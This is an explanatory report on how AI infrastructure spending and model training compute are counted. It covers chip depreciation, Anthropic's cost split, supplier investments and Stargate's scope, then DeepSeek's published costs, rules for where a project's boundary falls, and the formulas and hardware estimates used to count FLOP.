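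Hudson Labs, which analyses company filings, found that Microsoft's annual reports give server and network equipment a useful life of two to six years. The same $60 million of servers would cost $30 million a year over two years or $10 million a year over six. Microsoft raised the life of its servers from four years to six in 2022, and reported that the change added $3.7 billion to its operating income for the following year.

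People disagree about how long AI chips stay useful. New chips do far more work for the same electricity, so an old chip may stop being worth running long before it breaks. But the H100 went on sale in 2022, and its rental price was rising in 2026. That supports a useful life of more than three years, at least while computing is scarce. It is weaker evidence for six years, because a glut of newer chips could quickly push rental prices down.

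The yearly expense also depends on the mix of purchases. 财联社 reported that about 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in July to September 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from half in the same quarter of 2025. Suppose the short-lived assets last six years and everything else lasts as long as Microsoft's buildings, which is 15 years under the old assumption and 25 under the new one. The 2025 quarter's purchases would then add about $4.1 billion to each full year's depreciation, and the 2026 quarter's about $6.1 billion. Capital expenditure rose by 30%, but the yearly expense it creates would rise by about 50%. The calculation is rough because long-lived spending includes land, which companies don't depreciate.

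### Anthropic's computing bill

A developer that rents its chips makes fewer of these choices about hardware, but it must still decide which activity to charge for them. Anthropic's bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 is split across three lines of its accounts. Cost of revenue covers serving paying customers. Research and development covers training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes fees to partners that sell Claude and, it seems, the cost of letting people use Claude for free.

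Only some of the amounts come from Anthropic:

| Amount | $ billion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | 8.95 | Anthropic's filing |
| Cost of revenue | 2.38 | Anthropic's filing |
| Free access to Claude | 0.64 at most | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use | 5.93 at least | What remains after subtraction |

The remainder is a lower limit because Tom's Hardware gave an upper limit for free access. That upper limit looks high. The same estimate for the first half of 2025 was $119 million, while Hindustan Times put Anthropic's entire spending on sales, marketing and partnerships in that period at $120 million, so the estimate seems to attribute almost all of that spending to free access. If free access cost nothing, the remainder for 2026 would be $6.57 billion, and higher still if cost of revenue includes things other than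 computing, such as customer support.

The $5.93 billion also combines different kinds of spending. It would include the cost of a large training run, a failed experiment and an employee using Claude to write an email, so it is not an estimate of what Anthropic spent on training models.

Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the cost of its shared pool of chips between customers and research, and the method could change the split a great deal. Suppose a company rents 100 chips. Customers need 60 of them at the busiest hour but only 30 on average, and researchers use whatever is free. If the company divides the bill by hours of use, customers account for 30% of it and research for 70%. If it instead assigns to customers the cost of all the chips it must keep ready for them, they account for 60% and research for 40%. Both methods are reasonable, and the total bill is the same.

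Investors care about this split because it affects how profitable the product looks. Anthropic had $16.29 billion of revenue in the half-year and kept about 85% of it after the cost of serving customers. If it had recorded another $1 billion of computing as a cost of serving customers instead of as research, it would have kept about 79%, with the same operating loss.

A developer can also record the cost of training a model in an earlier year than the revenue the model helps to earn. US accounting rules generally require companies to record research and development as an expense straight away. A developer that trains a model in June and sells it from July therefore records the whole training cost before any of the revenue. It would spread the cost of a chip bought in June over several years. A rapidly growing developer can therefore report a loss even if each of its models eventually earns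 more than it cost.

### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Some of Anthropic's largest suppliers are also its investors. Hindustan Times reported that Amazon had invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, and that Google had invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion more. Both promises are conditional. Critics call these arrangements circular, because a supplier can invest in a customer and get the money back as payment for computing.

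Companies record an investment separately from the purchases it funds. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, it records its shares in the developer as an asset. When the developer spends the $10 billion on computing from the same company, the developer records an expense and the cloud company records revenue. A journalist who added the investment to the purchases would report $20 billion of AI spending, counting the same $10 billion twice.

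But the computing is real, and the cloud company has to pay for the chips and electricity to provide it. If that costs $6 billion, the company has in effect paid $6 billion for its shares in the customer. It will report a $4 billion profit on the sale, but it gains overall only if the shares turn out to be worth more than $6 billion. The main danger for the cloud company's investors is that its revenue depends on a customer that could not pay without its help.

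The investments alone are too small to fund Anthropic's contracts. Amazon's $33 billion, including the part it has only promised, is 30% of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Google's $43 billion is about 38% of the $114.5 billion minimum in the October prospectus. Anthropic can also borrow up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through notes that convert into shares. Even if the full $77 billion came on top of the promised investments, which is doubtful, the suppliers' money would cover about 40% of what Anthropic owes the three companies under those minimums and the Broadcom leases. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and other investors.

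Anthropic has also become less dependent on investors' money to pay for computing. In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on computing and had $4.6 billion of revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TheZvi quotes. Investors or lenders had to cover at least $2.7 billion of that bill. In the first half of 2026, revenue was almost twice the computing bill. The accusation of circularity is therefore stronger for 2025 than for 2026, though it could become stronger again when the larger contracts start.

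Part of a customer's payment can also return to the company that collected it. Cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. When a business buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, which then pays Amazon for computing. Anthropic seems to count the customer's full payment as revenue and the fee as a sales cost, since its partner fees rose by $2.7 billion in a year. Adding Amazon's receipts from the customer to its receipts from Anthropic would count part of the customer's payment twice.

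Suppliers also record gains when their customer's value rises. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in April to June 2026, according to its quarterly filing, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its own stake in the same quarter. The same rise in Anthropic's value caused most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss, because of its convertible notes. Neither the gains nor that part of the loss changed how much computing anyone bought, so neither belongs in a total of AI spending.

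Even adjusted profits don't exclude such stakes consistently. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show net income up 32% in July to September 2026, but only 18% after removing the effect of its investment in OpenAI. In the previous quarter, Microsoft also removed the effect of OpenAI but left in the $3.2 billion Anthropic gain, so the adjusted figure overstated its profit without AI investments by that amount, before tax.

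### What counts as Stargate

Accounting rules set a legal boundary on what counts towards a single company's totals, but a named programme may have no such boundary. OpenAI's January 2025 announcement described Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. It named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX as the first investors. Later announcements used the name more loosely.

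By September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank were counting a site in Abilene, Texas, five other US sites and projects with CoreWeave as part of Stargate. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had not been among the partners in January. The three companies put the total at nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. OpenAI had also given the Stargate name to a project in the United Arab Emirates. A count of everything called Stargate would include that project, but the original description covered only the United States.

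The list of partners doesn't settle whose spending counts either. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle installs the chips and OpenAI rents the computing. Crusoe was not one of the first investors, so a total limited to the investors' own money would leave out its buildings, along with anything paid for with loans. A total that included Crusoe's buildings, Oracle's chips and OpenAI's rent would count much of the site twice, as in the single-chip example. The January announcement also named Microsoft as a technology partner, and OpenAI later agreed to buy $250 billion of its cloud services, but the announcement has no rule for deciding whether such a purchase is part of Stargate.

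The years are just as uncertain. Crusoe started building at Abilene in June 2024, seven months before the announcement, so a strict four-year count would omit the earliest work. Oracle and OpenAI valued their partnership at more than $300 billion over five years, and the press reported that payments would start in 2027. If OpenAI pays in equal instalments from January 2027, it will have paid only about $120 billion when the four years end in January 2029.

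That one contract could therefore add $300 billion, $120 billion or nothing to Stargate's total. It would add nothing if the $500 billion is meant to measure construction and equipment, because then Oracle's spending on the sites should count and OpenAI's rent should not. In September 2025 the partners said they were on course to secure the full $500 billion by the end of the year, well ahead of the four-year schedule. They could have secured it by signing contracts, long before anyone had spent most of the money. They gave no breakdown by site, company and year that would let an outsider check.

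## Which work counts towards the cost and compute of one model

Stargate's partners never settled which companies, sites and years belong to it, and a single AI model has the same problem. A developer can say exactly when a model's final training run started and stopped, but that run depends on earlier experiments, on data generated by other models and sometimes on a model that another company gave away. The project boundary is the rule for which activities, organisations and dates belong in the total. Moving this boundary can change the cost of one model by a factor of ten, even if all the measurements stay the same.

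### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.576 million

The best-known published cost of a model comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Each trillion tokens took about 180,000 GPU-hours, so pre-training took

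14.8 × 180,000 = 2.664 million GPU-hours,

or about 54 days on all 2,048 chips. Two shorter stages complete the total:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, so the dollar figure is less certain than the hours. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, the same training would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the hours with a formula based on the model's size and the amount of training data. The result is about 2.5 million GPU-hours, roughly 10% below DeepSeek's figure, but the estimated cost is only $2.9 million because the paper assumes a much lower hourly price. This makes the hours for the final run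 believable, but the estimate doesn't cover what DeepSeek spent before that run.

DeepSeek stated in its report that the total covers only the official training and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train otherwise identical models with and without a feature to see whether it helps.

The report gives enough detail to estimate what some of those experiments cost. DeepSeek trained eight smaller models to test two design choices. Four had 15.7 billion parameters and four had 228.7 billion, and each was trained on 0.5 to 1.3 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, so the eight models together needed about 11% as much computation as V3's pre-training. At the same efficiency, they would have cost about $0.6 million. DeepSeek surely ran many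 more experiments, but it has not published a total.

The $10,000 for post-training also looks too small to include all the work behind it, and the cost table has no separate line for that work. To produce training examples, DeepSeek used an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, and trained specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming. For creative writing and simple questions, it used an older model, V2.5, to write the answers and paid people to check them.

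### R1's $294,000 and the estimates of hardware spending

DeepSeek gave a separate figure for R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost at $294,000 for 147,000 GPU-hours, again at $2 an hour. R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, took 101,000 of those hours, R1 itself took 41,000, and creating training examples took 5,000.

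The boundary here is an odd one. DeepSeek counted R1-Zero, which is a different model, but left out the V3 base model on which it built both. It also left out preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* made clear that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model. Adding the two stages that produced the base model gives

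(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 147,000) × $2 = $5.86 million.

TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* invited a worse comparison by contrasting the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training its foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. That compares one late stage of DeepSeek's work with the whole training of OpenAI's models. TechSpot also reported that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, which comes to $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The other $212,000 went on R1-Zero and the training examples.

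Outside estimates are far higher than DeepSeek's $5.576 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that estimates for V3 ran from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. Chips remain useful after a training run ends, so the SemiAnalysis estimate and DeepSeek's figure could both be right.

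| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| $294,000 | What would it cost to turn V3's base model into R1, for someone who already knew how? |
| $5.576 million | What would it cost to rent the chips to repeat V3's official training? |
| $5.86 million | What would it cost to rent the chips to repeat R1's training, including its base model? |
| Over $500 million | How much had the company invested in hardware for all its work? |

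None of these figures measures how much DeepSeek spent to discover how to make V3, which is what many readers wanted to know. That amount would include the cost of the experiments and the researchers' pay, but only part of the cost of the hardware.

### The disputed items

Experiments are usually the largest item that published costs leave out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Two of the three, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their spending when they went public.

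| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough. Most of the gap between MiniMax and the others comes from one family of video models, Hailuo. Excluding those models from the final runs would put MiniMax's share at about 12%. Z.ai's total includes only computing it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower. For OpenAI, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, started from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over an unstated number of years. Epoch assumed two, which made the research spending $2 billion. If OpenAI used three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would account for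 about 8%.

The shares also measure money rather than operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a carefully planned final run. If final runs achieved 35% utilisation and everything else achieved 15%, a company that spent 10% of its budget on final runs would do about 21% of its operations in them.

If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern as the three companies', $5.576 million for the final run would imply a total of roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, because a company that learns from its rivals' published work may need fewer experiments. But an estimate in the tens of millions could be right without DeepSeek having lied about V3.

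Counting experiments can change which of two models used more computation. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computation in GPT-5's final run than in GPT-4.5's, but probably more in developing GPT-5 as a whole. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Failed runs raise a smaller version of the same problem. When training goes wrong, a developer may return to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat several days of work. A count of GPU-hours would normally include the lost days, but a formula based on the size of the model and its training data would not. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier copy, but if it had lost five days of its 54-day run, the two methods would have differed by about 9% for that reason alone.

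Data generation is harder to classify, because developers increasingly use models to write training text for other models. Erben and colleagues propose counting computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would leave out computation used to generate data that the developer could reuse for other models.

Erben and colleagues illustrate the rule with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for a good choice and only 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from the result. Counting only the learning would miss over 99% of the computation. The search depended on what the system had learned so far, so it would count under their rule. The opposite case is phi-4, a Microsoft model that learned largely from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.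 Epoch AI estimated that generating this text took about 25% as much computation as phi-4's pre-training. Microsoft could have used the same text to train another model, so the rule would exclude that computation.

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student's compute total could include its own training, generating those outputs, and training the teacher. Epoch AI notes that existing policies typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute, so counting the teacher's training can raise the total by a factor of more than 30.

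The teacher model may also belong to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's accounts could show at most what it paid for access, which would be far less than Anthropic spent developing Claude.

Starting from a model that someone else has released for free can save even more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the training effort behind many models, including two with 70 billion parameters. Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, took about 6 million GPU-hours. The developers of a SEA-LION model for South-East Asian languages started from Meta's Llama and used about 76,000 GPU-hours, roughly one-eightieth as many. Both figures can be correct, but SEA-LION's omits the work Meta had already done to train Llama.

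The same list gives a cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1. The MiniMax figure covers only reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. MiniMax had already trained the model on 7.5 trillion tokens, and on more before that. A reader who missed the label on the MiniMax figure would conclude that MiniMax had built a comparable model for a tenth of the price.

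Staff pay adds nothing to a model's training compute, but it can make up most of the cost of a cheap model. A hypothetical team of 100 researchers earning $100,000 each would cost $10 million a year, nearly twice the figure for V3's official training. A rental price of $2 an hour covers the pay of the people who run the data centre, but not of those who design the model. Including researchers' pay also means dividing their time among models, since few will have worked on only one.

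### A narrow rule and a broad one

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* of 2024 sets out a narrow way to measure training compute. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a broader boundary, which takes in everything that the developer spends upstream of the finished model, with exemptions for openly available resources and for work done only to reduce risk to society. Applied to the disputed items, the two approaches give these results:

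| Work | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Count | Count |
| Experiments and discarded branches | Leave out | Count |
| Training a separate teacher | Leave out | Count, if the developer paid for it |
| Training of an open model used as the starting point | Count | Leave out |
| Work done only to reduce risk to society | No exemption | Leave out |

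The entries for teachers and open models follow from the Forum's general principles. The Forum treats models that a developer trained together as one model, and separately trained models as separate. It treats different versions of a base model as variants, each of which includes the base model's computation. The narrow rule can therefore give a larger total than the broad rule. For SEA-LION, the narrow rule would include Meta's training of Llama, while the broad rule would include little more than the 76,000 GPU-hours and any experiments.

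The Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. It also excludes recomputation, which repeats calculations to save memory, because it doesn't make the model more capable. The Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%, and would ask developers to report only the best variant of each base model every six months. These rules keep the paperwork manageable and let outsiders estimate the total from a model's size and training data, without the developer's records.

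The strongest objection to the Forum's rule is that developers could move work outside the boundary. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher that it never releases, then 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student that performs nearly as well. The rule counts only the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP towards the student, even though the student would be much weaker without the teacher. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from a much larger one called Behemoth. A regulator could not assume that a company had distilled a model to avoid the rules, because small models are cheaper to run and developers have good commercial reasons to make them this way.

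Discarded branches also shape the final model through the researchers, who choose its design because they have seen the alternatives fail, so the claim that these branches leave no information in the model is too narrow. A competitor who learns which design worked can skip many of those experiments. The Forum's measure is therefore useful for estimating the resources needed to repeat a training run, but it understates those used to find the design.

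The case for the broad rule is that it makes these manoeuvres pointless, because the developer must count the teacher model, the experiments and the generated data wherever it does the work. The exemption for open resources spares a small developer from reporting computation it didn't pay for and can't measure. The safety exemption keeps a company from crossing a threshold merely because it tested its model more thoroughly, although people disagree about which work counts as safety work.

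Shared research is the biggest problem for the broad rule. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research that contributes to two models, then $20 million on the final run for model A and $5 million on the final run for model B. The company could divide the research in several ways:

| Treatment of the $100 million | Model A ($ million) | Model B ($ million) | Sum ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
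| Leave it out | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Charge it all to the first model released | 120 | 5 | 125 |
| Divide it in proportion to the final runs | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Divide it equally | 70 | 55 | 125 |
| Charge it in full to both | 120 | 105 | 225 |

Model B's cost ranges from $5 million to $105 million, depending on how much of the $100 million of shared research it includes, and measuring the chips can't determine which figure is right. If the models split the research cost, the company could also lower model A's total by releasing more models that draw on the same research. Counting the full research cost towards each model prevents this, and it works for a regulatory threshold, which applies to one model at a time. But it counts the $100 million twice if anyone adds the two models' costs together.

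Two models can each depend on work done for the other. DeepSeek, for example, built R1 on V3's base model and trained the finished V3 on outputs from an internal version of R1. If each model's total included the other's, it would count the same work several times.

A drawback of exempting open resources is that a developer that starts from a powerful free model could report a very small total for a very capable product. Unless the rule prohibited it, a company could even release its own teacher model openly and then claim the exemption for the student model.

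A teacher model is easier to assign than general research because it has its own training record and the developer knows which students learned from it. Counting the developer's own teachers but not general experiments would close the most obvious loophole without requiring anyone to divide a research budget. It would still understate the cost of discovery, so an investor would also need the research total. Epoch AI suggests that regulators could avoid the problem by setting rules for whole organisations instead of individual models. The $100 million would then be counted once instead of being divided among models.

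### Whether growth makes the details unimportant

Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds*, thought the exact method of measurement was not critical, because the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. They considered the treatment of post-training important, but recommended measuring only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the computation, and at most about 14%, except in one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, often after another company has released it, so measuring every version would be burdensome.

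Their argument about growth is easy to test. If leaving out some work makes a total too low by a factor of *k*, the reported figure lags behind the full one by

12 × ln(*k*) / ln(4) months,

which is how long the largest runs take to grow by that factor.

| Work left out | Factor *k* | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, at the usual 1% | 1.01 | About 3 days |
| Fine-tuning, at 14% | 1.14 | About 5 weeks |
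| Generated data, at phi-4's 25% | 1.25 | About 2 months |
| Reinforcement learning equal to pre-training | 2 | 6 months |
| All research outside final runs, at MiniMax's to OpenAI's share of spending | 4.4 to 10.4 | 13 to 20 months |

Heim and Koessler were right about fine-tuning in 2024, because leaving it out creates a lag of only a few weeks, which hardly matters to a regulator who wants to identify the largest models. But leaving out experiments creates a lag of more than a year, even if the true figure for experiments is somewhat smaller when measured in computing operations than in dollars.

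Reinforcement learning has weakened the claim that post-training uses little compute compared with pre-training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a developer whose reasoning training started at 10% of pre-training compute would use equal amounts for both within four to seven months. A chip shortage would soon slow this growth, but by then a rule that counts only pre-training could already miss half of the total.

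The published cases are still well below that level. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours are about 5% of the combined total for R1 and its base model, much less than the 20% that Erben and colleagues cited before DeepSeek disclosed its figures. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning took about 258,000 GPU-hours. Its 7.5 trillion tokens of further pre-training would have taken about 1.7 million GPU-hours at DeepSeek's efficiency, so reinforcement learning added roughly 15%, or less if the earlier pre-training is counted too. But neither company was spending on OpenAI's scale, and Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

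That 2025 study, which Heim also co-wrote, recommends a more inclusive rule than his paper with Koessler did. Developers would count post-training by default, but could skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. R1's post-training would have been well below that limit at 5%, and right at the limit under the earlier estimate.

Counting post-training would not make the total a much better guide to what a model can do, because post-training can improve a model a lot while adding little compute. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it with less than 10% more computation. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%.

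The growth argument also applies only to a regulator looking for the largest models. It doesn't help an investor who wants to know what a model cost, or a reader comparing DeepSeek's $5.576 million with OpenAI's $5 billion. DeepSeek's figure covers a single model's official training, while OpenAI's, which is about 900 times larger, covers a year of the company's research.

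## How operations are counted

A developer and a regulator may agree on which work to count for a model and still disagree about how many operations that work took. The chips that train a model don't perform exactly the operations its design requires, and they always perform fewer than their advertised speed would allow.

### Required, performed and possible operations

The design of a model and the amount of training data determine how many multiplications and additions the training requires. The chips may perform more, for example because the software repeats some calculations to save memory. The number of possible operations is how many the same chips would have performed if they had run at their theoretical peak speed the whole time. In a hypothetical run, the training requires 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the chips perform 8 × 10²⁴ but could have performed 20 × 10²⁴.

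*FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026), a paper on comparing the efficiency of AI models on different chips, makes a similar distinction between logical FLOPs and hardware FLOPs. It also describes a continuing debate about whether either count is a good guide to training time or energy use.

All of these are totals, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an A100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Many writers use "FLOPs" for a total and "FLOPS" for a speed. Heim and Koessler recommend writing "FLOP" for the total.

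A US executive order of October 2023, which the government revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total and, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on large computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, or about a month at 40% of that speed.

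### The architecture method: parameters and tokens

The architecture method calculates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. In the forward pass, the computer processes each token by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter.

The training software then compares the model's prediction with the correct answer and works backwards through the model's layers. For each parameter it makes two calculations. One finds how the parameter should change, and the other passes the error back to the layer before. Each again takes a multiplication and an addition, so this backward pass takes four operations per parameter. The two passes together take six, which gives the formula

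training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Changing the parameters adds almost nothing to the total, because the software does it only once for each large batch of tokens.

Apertus, the Swiss model, is a good test of the formula because its developers published its dimensions, its training data and their code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

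6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations from a more detailed calculation, 7% more than the short formula gives. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same text. These comparisons don't involve parameters, so the short formula misses them. Erben and colleagues found a similar gap for Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

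Even the detailed count depends on which token comparisons are included. The Apertus code compares each token with all 4,096 tokens in the passage, although a language model can use only the earlier ones. Excluding the unnecessary half would reduce the total to about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Attention accounts for a much larger share of the operations when texts are long, because each token is compared with more tokens. The longest texts in Apertus's training had 65,536 tokens, and at that length the short formula would miss at least a third of the operations. The effect on the estimate for Apertus was small, because the model was trained on texts longer than 4,096 tokens only in a late stage.

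The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a test for when the short formula is safe. The number of parameters should be much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's context, which is the text it handles at once. That test seems far too easy to pass. Apertus has a context of 65,536 tokens, one-twelfth of which is about 5,500, and it has 70 billion parameters. A better test would compare the 5,500 with the width of the model's layers, which for Apertus is 8,192 and so not much larger.

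The number of training tokens should include repeats, so a token the model trains on twice counts as two. One language model in the Commission's examples trained on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset instead would make the operation count 164 times too small.

### When only part of the model works on each token

A dense model such as Apertus uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so the formula should include only the parameters active for each token.

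For DeepSeek-V3, the 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, about 18 times as much. That mistake would move the model from a third of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to six times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines include a version of the formula that uses total parameters, but only for dense models.

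Comparing the estimate with the chips' peak speed is a quick way to catch this mistake. DeepSeek's chips have about the same peak speed as the H100. At the peak for 8-bit numbers, the fastest format DeepSeek used, they could have performed at most 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, so the estimate of 6.0 × 10²⁵ is impossible.

The multiplier of six also changes when a developer trains only some of the parameters, as often happens in fine-tuning. The software still passes errors back through the frozen parameters but doesn't work out how to change them, so Erben and colleagues count four operations per frozen parameter. If a developer fine-tuned only 1 billion of a model's 70 billion parameters, the total would be about a third lower than the standard formula gives.

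Generating text requires only a forward pass, which takes two operations per active parameter for each token. Generation can account for most of the computation in reinforcement learning. If the developer trained on only one in ten of the model's answers, each token used for training would require six operations per parameter for the learning and another 20 for generating all ten answers. A count based only on the tokens used for training would miss more than three-quarters of the computation.

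### The hardware method: chips and time

The hardware method starts from the possible operations and reduces them to allow for the speed the chips achieved:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the Commission's guidelines call for calculating each period separately and adding the results. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a smaller language model, describes a training stage that lasted about 20 hours and used up to 512 A100 chips. Multiplying the largest number of chips by the length of the stage would give 10,240 GPU-hours, about five times the roughly 2,000 reported for that stage.

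Utilisation is usually the hardest input to get right, partly because people use the word for different things. Erben and colleagues define it as the rate at which the chips process tokens, divided by the fastest rate the model and hardware would theoretically allow. On this definition, the hypothetical run above has a utilisation of 30%, because it required 6 × 10²⁴ of a possible 20 × 10²⁴ operations. Including the repeated calculations would make it 40%. Some monitoring software instead reports the share of time a chip is busy, which could be close to 100% for the same run. The guidelines call for the average "GPU utilisation" without defining it.

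*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters developed from an open Chinese one. The report gives measured utilisation of 56% to 85% in the main stages of training and estimates a total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have given less than half that total. A measurement should normally be better than an assumption, but 85% is well above the usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, so a regulator would want to know whether it measures arithmetic or only how long the chips were busy.

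Utilisation also varies within a single programme. During post-training, according to *EngGPT2*, chips spend much of their time generating text one token at a time, waiting for each other and running evaluations, all of which use little of their arithmetic capacity. Applying pre-training utilisation to those hours would overstate the computation. The error was probably small for EngGPT2, because post-training took only about 4,000 of its 250,000 GPU-hours, but it would be larger for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

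Cluster size matters too, because more chips have to exchange more data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus on clusters of 32 to 4,096 chips, keeping the total batch of tokens the same. On the largest cluster, each chip worked at 80% of the efficiency it had on the smallest. The same training would therefore need 25% more GPU-hours on the largest cluster, for the same number of operations.

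Hardware failures cause less error than their frequency might suggest. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 30 minutes, but chip failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Time spent on repairs or waiting for data can still be substantial, especially early in a project, so an estimator needs to know whether the reported hours include it.

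### Both methods applied to Apertus

The main training run of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia GH200 chips. Their peak speed for 16-bit numbers is about the same as the H100's, which the Commission puts at 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At that speed, the chips could have performed

6 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² = 2.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developers didn't give a utilisation figure in their account of the run, but they reported that each chip processed 723 tokens per second when 4,096 chips worked together. At six operations per parameter, each token takes 420 billion operations, so each chip achieved about 304 × 10¹² FLOP per second, or 31% of its peak.

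| Estimate for Apertus 70B | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Six × parameters × tokens | 6.3 |
| Developers' detailed count | 6.7 |
| GPU-hours at 31% utilisation | 6.6 |
| GPU-hours at 50% utilisation | 10.7 |
| 90 days on 4,096 chips, at 31% utilisation | 9.7 |

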